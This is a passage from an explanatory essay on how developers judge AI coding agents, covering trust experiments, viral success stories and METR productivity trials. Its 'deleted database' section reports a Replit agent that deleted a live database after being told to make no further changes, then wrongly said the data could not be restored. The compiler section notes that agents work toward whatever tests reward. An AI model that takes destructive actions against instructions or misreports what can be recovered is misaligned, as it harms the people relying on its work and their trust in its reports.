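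People also expect AI to make the choices a human would. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a person's behalf. On average, their predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Developers may make the same mistake when an instruction leaves out a detail. Someone who asks an agent to end a customer's other sessions may expect it to keep the customer logged in on their current device, as a colleague would.

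### How failures spread

Several of these studies suggest that failures affect beliefs at least as much as successes do. A BERT model trained on the judgments that Vafa and colleagues collected predicted that a person would have, on average, a 46% chance of revising a belief after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

Distrust can also spread from one AI to others. Longoni, Cian and Kyung's *Algorithmic Transference* (2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 people on mistakes in public services, such as the allocation of benefits. Participants generalized more broadly from an AI's failure than from a human official's. The researchers think this is because people see AI systems as more similar to one another than humans are. Biswas and colleagues describe an experiment by Richardson and colleagues in which poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated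 ones. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) found a similar effect in moral judgments, where harmful behaviour by one AI damaged people's opinion of AIs in general.

Strange mistakes discourage people from using an AI more than understandable ones do. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents some useless answers from a real parenting chatbot. If the question is which car seat to buy, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake and advice about baby food is a strange one, though both are equally unhelpful. Among people who saw the more understandable kind of mistake, 49% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the stranger kind. Most of the chatbot's answers were highly useful, so the strange mistakes put people off a good tool.

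All this would tend to produce undertrust, but only when people notice the failure. The parents could see at once that an answer about baby food was useless, but the developer can't generalize from a fault in the password change until somebody finds it.

### First impressions

The largest direct test of whether early successes make people more lenient toward an AI's later work found no such effect. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. Everyone saw ten tables. The first three figures were all correct for half of the participants and all wrong for the other half. The remaining seven, four of them wrong, were the same for everyone. The two groups did about equally well on those seven, both at catching errors and at leaving correct figures alone.

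People's existing attitudes to AI mattered more. Beck and colleagues had measured these a week earlier for 1,230 of the participants. Those who viewed AI more favourably accepted more of its errors and were less accurate overall, although the sceptics rejected more correct figures. Because the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, something else about the sceptics may explain the difference.

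Participants also made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value to flag an error. A bonus for accuracy had no clear effect. People caught 82% of spelling mistakes and invented values but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to spot.

One experiment is not enough to show that first impressions don't matter. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Nourani and colleagues, which found that people relied on a system more, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. Participants in the emissions study also had to work out for themselves whether the first three figures were right, so some who saw three wrong figures may not have realized it.

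In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants trusted a reliable AI more than an unreliable one only when they were told the correct answers. They answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI that argued for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, those with the reliable AI accepted its advice 67% of the time, compared with 21% for those with the unreliable one. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% for the reliable AI and 48% for the unreliable one.

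Even with feedback, people tended to rely heavily on the AI from the start, rather than coming to trust it through its successes. They relied on it less when they found that it was wrong.

### Vivid memories and small samples

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a habit that could lead developers to make too much of an agent's best work. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which is called availability. In an experiment from their 1973 paper on the subject, people listened to a list of names, such as 19 famous women and 20 less famous men, and then judged whether it contained more women or more men. Of 99 people, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the more famous names.

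Developers may remember the evening when the agent found the team's worst bug more easily than a dull half-hour spent repairing its work, just as people remember famous names more easily than obscure ones. This comparison is plausible, but it is an inference, because people in the AI experiments described above gave their judgements shortly after seeing the AI's answers and had little chance to remember some and forget others.

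The second habit is expecting a small sample to closely resemble the population it comes from, which Tversky and Kahneman ironically called belief in the "law of small numbers". In a survey described in their 1971 paper, they asked 84 researchers at psychology conferences how likely a statistically significant result from 20 subjects was to reach significance again with ten more. The typical answer was 85%, while a reasonable estimate was about 48%. A developer might make the same mistake by treating three good results as a reliable measure of an agent's success rate.

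Researchers have measured how far people revise their beliefs about an AI after each result, and the answer points the other way. Biswas and colleagues found that participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far as probability theory requires, given how firmly they held their initial beliefs. Someone who starts with a uniform prior, for example, should go from 50% to 67% after one success. At half speed they would reach only 58%. The bids collected by Anthis and colleagues also moved slowly. Someone who took the demonstrations at face value would have bid 20 cents less after five failures in ten than after one, but the actual difference was 6 cents. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have been allowing for their own mistakes too.)

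If people usually react this cautiously, a developer who gives an agent a 90% chance after seeing it find one bug probably already thought highly of it. But the half-speed figure comes from routine questions and may not apply to a bug that the whole team had failed to find for a week.

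## Which experiences and stories shape developers' beliefs about agents?

If people revise their beliefs as slowly as those experiments suggest, a developer who trusts an agent with login sessions after one good evening probably already thought well of agents. Some of that opinion comes from the developer's own work, and the rest from colleagues, videos and strangers' posts. Some of the most widely read posts describe feats that few developers will ever attempt.

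### Experience first, research papers fifth

Some of the best evidence on where programmers' beliefs come from predates coding agents. For *Belief & Evidence in Empirical Software Engineering* (2016), Devanbu, Zimmermann and Bird asked 564 Microsoft employees in software jobs how much they agreed with 16 claims, such as that code reviews reduce defects. Respondents then ranked the influences behind the two opinions they held most strongly. Personal experience almost always came first, peers typically second, and mentors or managers third. Research papers came fifth out of six, below trade magazines.

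Experience can mislead even a large group of professionals. Devanbu and colleagues studied two Microsoft projects, an operating system and a web service, each with around 8,000 developers in dozens of cities. People working on the operating system tended to think that geographically scattered teams write buggier code, while those on the web service tended to disagree. In both projects' records, distance made very little difference.

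Selective memory may contribute to mistaken beliefs. Devanbu and colleagues imagine a developer who vividly recalls one miserable struggle with a colleague's bad bug fix, forgets the many fixes that caused no trouble, and then argues that all bug fixes are risky. They did not test this explanation. Their ranking also depends on people knowing what shaped their own opinions, and it may overstate the role of experience because they asked only about the strongest opinions. Someone trying a new kind of tool has little experience to draw on, so other people's accounts probably have more influence.

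### Watching someone else's screen

For *It would work for me too* (2022), Cheng, Wang and colleagues interviewed 17 developers about how online communities affected their trust in code generators. At the time of the interviews, in the summer of 2022, these tools suggested lines and functions but did not handle whole projects. One participant decided to try Copilot after watching a YouTube video of somebody using it, thinking "that's how it would work for me too."

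The same participant recognized that a screenshot of one cool suggestion would not prove that Copilot was good overall. Others wanted to see real projects with many files, a range of programming languages, and the tool's failures as well as its successes. One had watched a video in which an assistant called Kite both succeeded and failed, so they set modest expectations. Exaggerated success stories can also make developers trust a tool too little. Another participant had read that the assistant Tabnine wrote 20 to 30% of the code in a file, found that it mostly just completed lines, and gave up on it.

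People who posted successes often left out details that participants wanted, such as their settings and the surrounding project, so others could not reproduce the result. Good posts also took a lot of work. One participant stayed up until about 7 a.m. preparing a video about Copilot. Cheng and colleagues treat this work as an obstacle to sharing, but it probably also affects what people choose to share, since few would do that much work to document a suggestion that was only slightly helpful.

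Stories can also make people more careful. One participant began spending more time verifying code after reading about a security breach that Copilot's code had caused. Cheng and colleagues recruited people who already followed such discussions, so the interviews are better evidence of how stories influence trust than of how many developers they influence.

### Trusting the checks

Some developers are confident in the result but not very confident in the AI. Scholl, Lammert and Betz (2026) interviewed 26 professional developers in six countries and found that they trusted the checks around the AI more than the AI itself. This is the trust laundering that Baltes and colleagues warned about. The interviews showed that it works in layers, with developers first considering whether the code functions, then whether it suits the architecture, and finally whether it follows the project's design principles.

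*What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026), a report on a focus group, describes a similar attitude. Participants agreed that the automated tests and code analysis they already used for human work were still the right ones for AI work. One said, "It's the same level of distrust." They would accept a proposal they did not fully understand if they could estimate that any damage would be limited.

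That is a reasonable policy if the checks catch agents' mistakes as well as they catch people's. But the group usually thought of AI as a junior colleague or a subcontractor, which invites the human projection that Dreyfuss and Raux describe. An agent that can design a good system might still botch something elementary, which a junior colleague with the same ability would rarely do.

Developers can also overestimate an agent that relies on checks. As an invented example, suppose an agent's first attempt is right 70% of the time, and tests let it find and fix the faults in 80% of the rest. The developer sees a success rate of 94%. If the developer expects the same rate on a project with no tests, it will fall to 70%. Anyone who reads about a success without knowing what checks were behind it has the same problem.

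### An hour against a year

On 3 January 2026, Jaana Dogan, a principal engineer at Google, wrote on X that she had described a problem to Claude Code and "it generated what we built last year in an hour." The problem was building a distributed agent orchestrator, a system that coordinates many AI agents. The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land's *Google engineer's Claude Code confession rattles engineering teams* (2026).

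In posts collected by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, Dogan soon explained that her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no confidential details, and that she was building a toy version on top of some existing ideas to evaluate the tool. The next day she added that Google had built several versions over the past year without finding a clear winner. In a clarification carried by The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour what her team* (2026), she called her own version "a useful starting point" that was not fit for production.

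Google's engineers spent much of their year finding out which designs were good, while Claude Code spent its hour writing a simple version of one. It is hard to tell how much the agent contributed to the design. In her clarification, Dogan described what agents can do when someone prompts them with the best surviving ideas, but in another reply, which PPC Land quotes, she said that Claude Code arrived at the ideal pattern "without instructions". Even if it did, Dogan could recognize the pattern because she already knew which one was ideal. Someone without that knowledge might not have known whether to keep the same code. She advised sceptics to try an agent in a field where they are already expert.

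Readers drew different lessons. Paul Graham, a co-founder of the startup investor Y Combinator, concluded that AI "cuts through bureaucracy". Gene Sobolev had used agents to rebuild a system within hours, but put this down to three years spent working on the original. He added that a new idea had taken months to understand. Some accounts repeated the claim without its conditions. On 5 January, the day after Dogan's clarification, an article by Rahul M (2026), in *'This Isn't Funny'*, still carried the headline claim that Claude had built in one hour what took a team a year.

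### A browser built by a swarm

Later that month Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described a far larger experiment. Its engineer Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch and written over a million lines of code. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and his post got over 6 million views, according to Goldman's *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (2026).

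The pseudonymous developer embedding-shapes (2026) tried to run Cursor's browser. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* reports that the code failed to compile, with 34 errors, and that none of the previous 100 commits (saved sets of changes) compiled cleanly either. Within days Cursor had added instructions for building the browser. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison followed them and got a working window. The pages were legible, although one tab had a garbled name and a huge plus sign floated near Google's search button.

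Both observers may have been right about the version they looked at. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (Willison, 2026), Lin said that Cursor let agents introduce small errors because requiring a clean build after every change would have slowed the work down. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour. At that rate, 100 commits would span only a few minutes, though the ones that embedding-shapes tested may have been made more slowly.

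According to the same interview, the agents had a lot of help. They worked from the official specifications for web pages, compared screenshots of their results with reference images, and used Rust, a programming language whose compiler catches many mistakes. They also used outside libraries, including one that handles some of the page layout, although the aim was to build from scratch. JavaScript, which makes web pages interactive, did not work yet, and one agent had switched it off.

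Lin had begun the project on his own in November. Cursor tried two ways of coordinating agents, both of which failed, before finding one that worked. Lin gave no cost in dollars, but in his article he mentioned trillions of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. He also said that Cursor never intended the browser for production use.

Some readers took the experiment as evidence of general ability. Bill Chen, who evaluates models at OpenAI, told Goldman that the length of task an AI can complete on its own is a "very good indicator of how intelligent and how general a system is". This view has some support, since Ho and colleagues found that this length closely tracks a model's overall capability. But their measure comes from many tasks with a fixed standard of success, whereas Cursor had one project and nobody had said in advance what would count as a finished browser.

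Willison had predicted that someone would build a full browser mostly with AI by 2029, and now thought that forecast might be three years too late. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes how embedding-shapes, annoyed by the hype, then spent three days directing a single agent and produced a 20,000-line browser with no outside Rust libraries. In a reply to the Hacker News commenter Imustaskforhelp, Willison explained that Cursor's project had been exciting because it seemed to be the first real case of thousands of agents achieving something no other method could. Willison was now waiting for another example.

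Cursor's demonstration had encouraged the beliefs that agents can build a rough browser and that it takes many of them to do so. The critic's browser strengthened the first belief but undermined the second. A team that had heard only Cursor's story might have paid for hundreds of agents to do a job that one agent could do with a person guiding it.

Lin's article also reports that an agent made video rendering in an upcoming Cursor product 25 times faster, and that Cursor merged the code. This success is less spectacular than writing a browser and much closer to most developers' work, but Goldman's article does not mention it.

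### A compiler with very good tests

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini, documents a third success more fully. Carlini had 16 agents write a compiler, a program that translates source code, in this case C, into instructions for a processor. The agents wrote 100,000 lines over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build Linux for three types of processor and had a 99% pass rate on most of the standard test suites.

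The agents had no internet access, and Carlini let them choose their own tasks. He put most of his effort into the tests and other feedback. He explains that an agent will work towards whatever the tests reward, so the tests have to be nearly perfect or it will "solve the wrong problem". When the agents began to break old features as they added new ones, he built stricter automatic checks.

Linux was a particular difficulty. Compiling it is one giant task, so all 16 agents kept running into the same bug and overwriting one another's repairs. Carlini's solution was to use GCC, a long-established C compiler, as an answer key:

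1. GCC compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, and the new compiler handled the rest.
2. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had dealt with its share correctly.
3. If it failed, the fault lay somewhere in that share. The agent could hand more of those files back to GCC until it had narrowed down the cause.

Each agent could now look for different bugs in different files. Few software projects have a finished, trusted program that already does the same job. The developer with the password task doesn't have one, and would have to think of the stolen phone before writing a test for that case.

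Carlini also reported giving the same project to earlier Claude models, most of which could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project, and Opus 4.6 was the first to produce one that could. Because readers know about some failures as well as the success, Carlini's account is better evidence than Dogan's single weekend.

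The article acknowledges the compiler's faults. The compiler needed GCC for one part of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so the demonstration video used GCC's. Even with every optimization on, its code was less efficient than GCC's with every optimization off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems but did not fully succeed. He warned that people who watch an unsupervised agent pass its tests may think the work is finished, which he says is rarely true.

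The title of Analytics Vidhya's *Claude Agents Just Built a Fully Functioning C Compiler*, which continues "With Zero Human Input", leaves out much of this. The article says that established compilers are better optimized, but anyone who reads only the title won't learn that or find out about Carlini's tests. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler project LLVM, read the code itself. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, describes Lattner as generally impressed and reports his view that design and stewardship matter more as AI automates the writing of code.

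Lists of faults go out of date too. Carlini's list describes Opus 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced with much stronger models. Someone who remembers that Claude could not write a proper assembler may now underestimate it. Jonas Nelle, an engineer at Cursor, told Goldman that developers need to revisit their assumptions about models every few months.

### A deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, posted on X about building an app with Replit, whose agent can write and run an app from plain-language instructions. About a week in, Lemkin called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. Within days he reported that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent told him it could not restore the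 data, but he tried anyway and restored it himself.

Lemkin's praise, which came before the deletion, was about how quick and enjoyable it was to build an app. He may well have been right about that, so the deletion doesn't necessarily show that the praise was mistaken. But fast, enjoyable building is weak evidence that an agent will obey an instruction to stop. Inferring one from the other is the same jump between tasks that the developer makes in going from the bug to the password change.

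Developers need to know the conditions behind the failure, just as they do for the successes. The agent could work directly on live data, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologized and announced that the service would separate development databases from live ones. A developer who heard only that "an AI deleted a company's database" might distrust an agent that had no access to a database, or might never learn that the data was recovered.

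### Who was giving the instructions?

Dogan and Carlini knew a great deal about what they were asking for. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) suggests how much such knowledge may matter. The company analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions that around 235,000 people ran from October 2025 to April 2026. A model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them.

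The rating applies to the task rather than the person, so a senior engineer asking a first question about Rust counts as a beginner. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they know exactly which rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles one.

Models also judged whether each session had succeeded. "Verified success" required both a positive judgment and at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, a commit that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

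| Outcome | Users rated novice | Users rated intermediate or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Anthropic adjusted these figures to compare sessions of the same kind, value, subject and month, from people in the same broad type of occupation. Most of the improvement came between novice and intermediate, so working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough to get most of the benefit. Being a programmer mattered much less than knowing the subject. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

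The verified figures look low because a session can go well without leaving hard evidence, so they do not mean that Claude fails experts two times in three. They may also exaggerate the advantage of expertise, because asking Claude to run the tests makes a user look more expert and also leaves better evidence of success. Partial success depends less on such evidence, and the difference is still large by that measure. Novices failed completely in 23% of sessions, compared with 8 to 9% for users rated intermediate or higher. But a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so a session that is going badly could make its user look less expert. Anthropic could not observe whether anyone later used the code.

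If the pattern is real, a developer working on an unfamiliar task may not get an expert's results, even with the same agent. In the password example, someone who knows how sessions work would tell the agent to end those on every other device after a password change, then test this with two devices. A developer who asks only for password changes to be "more secure" may instead get neat code that enforces longer passwords.

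A striking story also shows less when more people use the agents. If one in a thousand of the people in Anthropic's sample had a success remarkable enough to post about, there would be 235 such stories, more than most developers would ever read. Those stories would look much the same whether the other 234,765 people were satisfied or frustrated.

### High use, low trust

Most developers don't say they trust AI, despite the many success stories. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (July 2026) reports that between the company's last two annual surveys, use of AI tools rose from 76% to 84% while trust in them fell from 40% to 29%. Wondrasek (2025), in *Why Developer Trust in AI Coding Tools Is Declining Despite Rising Adoption*, gives different figures for the same survey but a similar drop in trust, from 43% to 33%, with 46% of developers expressing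 distrust. Wondrasek also notes that the 84% includes people who only plan to use the tools.

The 2025 survey by DORA, Google's research programme on how organizations deliver software, similarly found that 90% of respondents used AI at work and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated.

Stack Overflow concludes that the more developers used AI, the less they trusted it. A rise in overall use and a fall in overall trust can't establish that. Regular users may trust the tools as much as ever, while newer users may be sceptics whose employers expect them to use AI. Scholl and colleagues found "compliance theater" around AI adoption and a disconnect between developers and management, which suggests that some developers use AI reluctantly.

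Developers who report low trust in AI may still overtrust agents on some tasks, because the surveys asked about AI in general and overtrust depends on the task. A developer who thinks an agent gets 60% of its work right would probably tell a survey that they distrust it. If the agent gets only 40% of session changes right, the same developer overtrusts it on those changes. The survey answers are also hard to compare with a success rate because people mean different things by trust. Baltes and colleagues found that even researchers who study trust seldom define it.

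People can also accept work from a tool they distrust, much as Skitka's students followed an aid whose accuracy they underestimated. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of developers' security awareness, describes an experiment in which developers often accepted insecure AI suggestions, such as MD5 hashing, an outdated method of protecting passwords, without checking them properly. It states that trust in AI assistants "remain[s] high" in security, although developers have little evidence that the assistants deserve it. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys unless trust varies considerably by subject or people show more trust in their behaviour than in their answers.

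Some of the distrust may well be excessive. Stated trust was falling while the models were improving quickly, and a developer who was let down by an assistant in 2024 may still be judging newer ones by that experience. Distrustful developers also have a sensible reason to keep using AI if it saves them more time than they lose to its mistakes. More than 80% of respondents to the DORA survey thought AI had made them more productive, though that too was their own estimate.

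## Can developers tell how much an agent helps them?

The people who told DORA that AI had made them more productive had no easy way to check. To know how much time an agent saved, a developer has to know how long the same task would have taken by hand. Almost nobody does a task both ways, so most people guess how long it would have taken without the agent. A developer who guesses too high will give the agent more work than its performance justifies, and will probably recommend it to colleagues too.

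Researchers can get around this by randomly assigning which tasks people do with AI and comparing the average results. In an early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), GitHub's own researchers asked 95 programmers to build a small JavaScript web server as quickly as possible, some of them with GitHub Copilot. Those with Copilot were 55% faster, which became the most repeated productivity figure in the literature reviewed in *Vibe Coding* (2026). A later field experiment in three organizations found a gain about half as large. But few developers mainly build small web servers from scratch, and the 2023 trial could not show how AI affects work on a large project that a developer already knows well.

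### Slower, but apparently faster

METR, a non-profit institute that measures what AI systems can do, ran a trial on that kind of work in early 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The trial went as follows:

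1. Each developer listed real tasks from their own project, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and broke up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI on that task.
4. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor's editor, which includes an agent, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.
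5. The developer did the work, usually recording the screen, submitted a pull request, made any changes the reviewer wanted and reported the total time.

Developers fixed the list of tasks before random assignment decided which ones allowed AI, so AI could not look helpful just because it led to more lines of code or more pull requests. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without.

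Becker and colleagues estimated AI's effect with the equation

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, and F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The forecast serves as a measure of difficulty, and ε covers everything else. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1, which came to 19% more time with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. (Simply dividing one average time by the other gives 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder, judging by the forecasts.)

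Nearly everyone had expected the opposite.

| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecasting | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecasting | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The developers' second estimate is the surprising one because they made it after doing the work. On these figures, a task that would take an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it. A developer who thinks AI cut the time by 20% must believe that the same task would have taken about 89 minutes without it.

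The developers' forecasts had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without, so they had a fair idea of which tasks would take longest. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. Even if the true slowdown was only 2%, at the favourable end of the interval, their estimate after the study was 22 percentage points too optimistic.

### What slowed them down

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers had an average of five years' experience on their projects, which left less for AI to contribute, and AI slowed them down more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were also large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code, and depended on knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer explained that the AI had no information showing that a particular line had to stay for backwards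 compatibility.

The AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to AI code. One spent at least an hour working with AI before discarding the result and solving the problem by hand.

The fifth cause was developers' optimism about AI. They could stop using it if they noticed it slowing them down, but those who thought it was saving them time had no reason to. Their mistaken belief therefore probably made their work take longer.

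The evidence for each cause is weak because it comes from small subgroups, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on any one piece of it.

The most common objection is that the developers were not used to the tool. Only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Prior users were slowed down about as much as the others, and leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The one developer known to have more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was roughly 25% faster with AI. After the paper came out, a second developer reported over 100 hours, and including that person's tasks reduces the estimated speedup to about zero. Two people are too few to show whether long practice helps. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks that inexperience with AI explains part of the developers' misjudgement, and the trial doesn't rule that out.

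The developers may have used the extra time to do a better job, but the evidence for this is mixed. They wrote 47% more code, relative to the forecast time, when AI was allowed, though that could be chance. However, the developers who said AI had led them to do more than the task required were slowed down less than the others, whereas this explanation predicts they would be slowed down more.

A different objection is that one trial of 16 people is weak evidence about what another trial would find. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the data on the assumption that AI's effect varies between studies as much as effects do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, a repeat of the trial could plausibly find that developers take anywhere from 55% less time with AI to 193% more, even with the same AI models. This is a good reason not to apply the 19% slowdown to other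 teams. It weakens the finding about perception less, because that finding compares what these developers believed with what happened to them.

Becker and colleagues say that AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code, and they expected better models to change the result.

### Why slow work might feel fast

The trial did not test why developers misjudged AI's effect, so the explanations here are hypotheses. The simplest is that they mistook ease for speed. One participant said working with AI felt like less effort, and another admitted not really thinking about some of the problems, although a third noticed no difference. After the study, 69% kept using Cursor. They may have valued something such as less tiring work and described it as time saved.

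Another possibility is that developers notice the time an agent saves more easily than the time they spend fixing its code. When an agent writes a whole function in seconds, the developer can see how much typing they avoided. Repairs come later, in small pieces, and feel like ordinary programming. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) cites a study in which the share of Copilot's suggestions that people accepted tracked their perceived productivity better than any other measure the researchers tried. This could happen because people judge the tool by the moments when it helps, or because better suggestions actually made them more productive.

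People may also discount the time they spend waiting, especially if they fill it with something else, as one of METR's participants did by going on Twitter. In the recordings the researchers analysed in detail, developers with access to AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for it and 9% reviewing and cleaning up its output.

Waiting and clean-up take too little time to account for the whole error. In a 71-minute task, they would take about nine minutes. A developer who forgot both would remember 62 minutes of work, which is still longer than the hour the task would have taken by hand. To believe in a 20% saving, the developer must also overlook other time spent, such as writing prompts, or overestimate how long the manual work would have taken. Overestimating would be especially easy, since the developer never did the task by hand.

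Other research suggests, less directly, that perceived gains tend to exceed measured ones. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, found that studies of perceived productivity were more consistently positive than studies that used objective measures or statistical tests. Some of the difference may be due to progress in AI. As METR points out, most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when people had better tools. METR knew of only one study, its own, that had compared estimates with measurements for the same people on the same scale.

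Usage logs do not settle the question either. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said that AI had increased their productivity, and logs showed that the number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Typing more is a poor sign of getting more done, so the logs are weak evidence for what the developers reported, even though the two results seem to agree.

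### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that it had become very difficult to run. It included 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, some of which were smaller and newer than before. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

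| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | 19% more | 2% more to 39% more |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both later intervals include zero, so on their own these results do not show that AI saved time. METR thinks they probably understate its benefit, because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

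For example, suppose a developer has 100 tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 70% on the other 40, for an average saving of 34%. If the developer withholds 30 of those 40 tasks from the trial, the measured average saving will be only 19%. Losing the developers who benefit most would also lower the measured saving.

The bias is in this direction only if developers have some idea of which tasks AI helps with. The first trial gives reason to doubt their estimates, but a developer who expects a task to take ten times as long by hand is probably right that AI helps at least somewhat.

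The trial had other problems. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of them. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline the work. Developers who did other work while an agent ran found it hard to say how much time each task had taken.

Based on the raw results and its conversations with participants, METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. The refusals also support this, but they are weaker evidence than they seem, because people can like a tool for reasons other than speed. One developer was torn between helping the research and how much they liked using AI.

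The 19% slowdown therefore applies to experienced developers using the tools of early 2025, and shouldn't be cited against current agents. The gap of almost 40 percentage points between the developers' estimates and the measured effect is a separate finding, because better agents could make developers much faster without making them any better at judging how much faster they are.

### Trials since then

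Researchers can stop people from withholding tasks by giving everyone the same one. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours of active work to make a program for training an AI model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

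The pilot had no group without AI, so it did not measure how much either model helped in total, and its single task may not be typical. But if a newer model can nearly halve the time an early-2026 model needs, estimates from 2025 are of very little use for judging today's agents.

Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) reports a trial that randomized people instead of tasks. Anthropic recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and gave 400 of them two months of access to Claude Code. Over six months, they started 14% more projects than a control group but did not submit or post more papers. They were also more likely than the control group to use AI to clean data (34% vs. 25%) and to check whether their results held up (39% vs. 28%).

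Six months is short for a research paper, so the extra projects may still lead to more papers. The trial also followed around 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own, and those who had adopted them by the start of the trial produced more research than those who had not. The random assignment suggests that at least some of this difference came from the kind of person who adopts agents early, though the early adopters had also had longer to learn. Anyone who compared only those two groups might credit the agents with the whole difference. Developers face the same problem when they notice that their most productive colleagues are keen on agents.

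### Speed and value

Even an accurate measure of speed can exaggerate how much an agent helps, because people change what they work on. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguishes AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work.

Suppose a developer uses an agent to fix a login bug in two hours instead of the four it would have taken by hand. The developer then uses the agent to build a dashboard in one hour instead of 15. The developer likes the dashboard but would never have spent 15 hours on it, and considers it worth three hours of ordinary work.

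| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 4 hours ÷ 2 hours | 2 times |
| Speed on current tasks | (4 + 15) ÷ (2 + 1) | 6.3 times |
| Value of work | (4 + 3) ÷ (2 + 1) | 2.3 times |

All three figures are correct. A developer who says "I work six times as fast now" is right about the three hours, but their employer is getting only a little over twice as much work.

In May 2026 METR published *Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, a survey that asked about speed and value separately. The 349 respondents included software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, including how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, an employer would need to replace them. The median answers about value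 were between 1.4 and 2 times.

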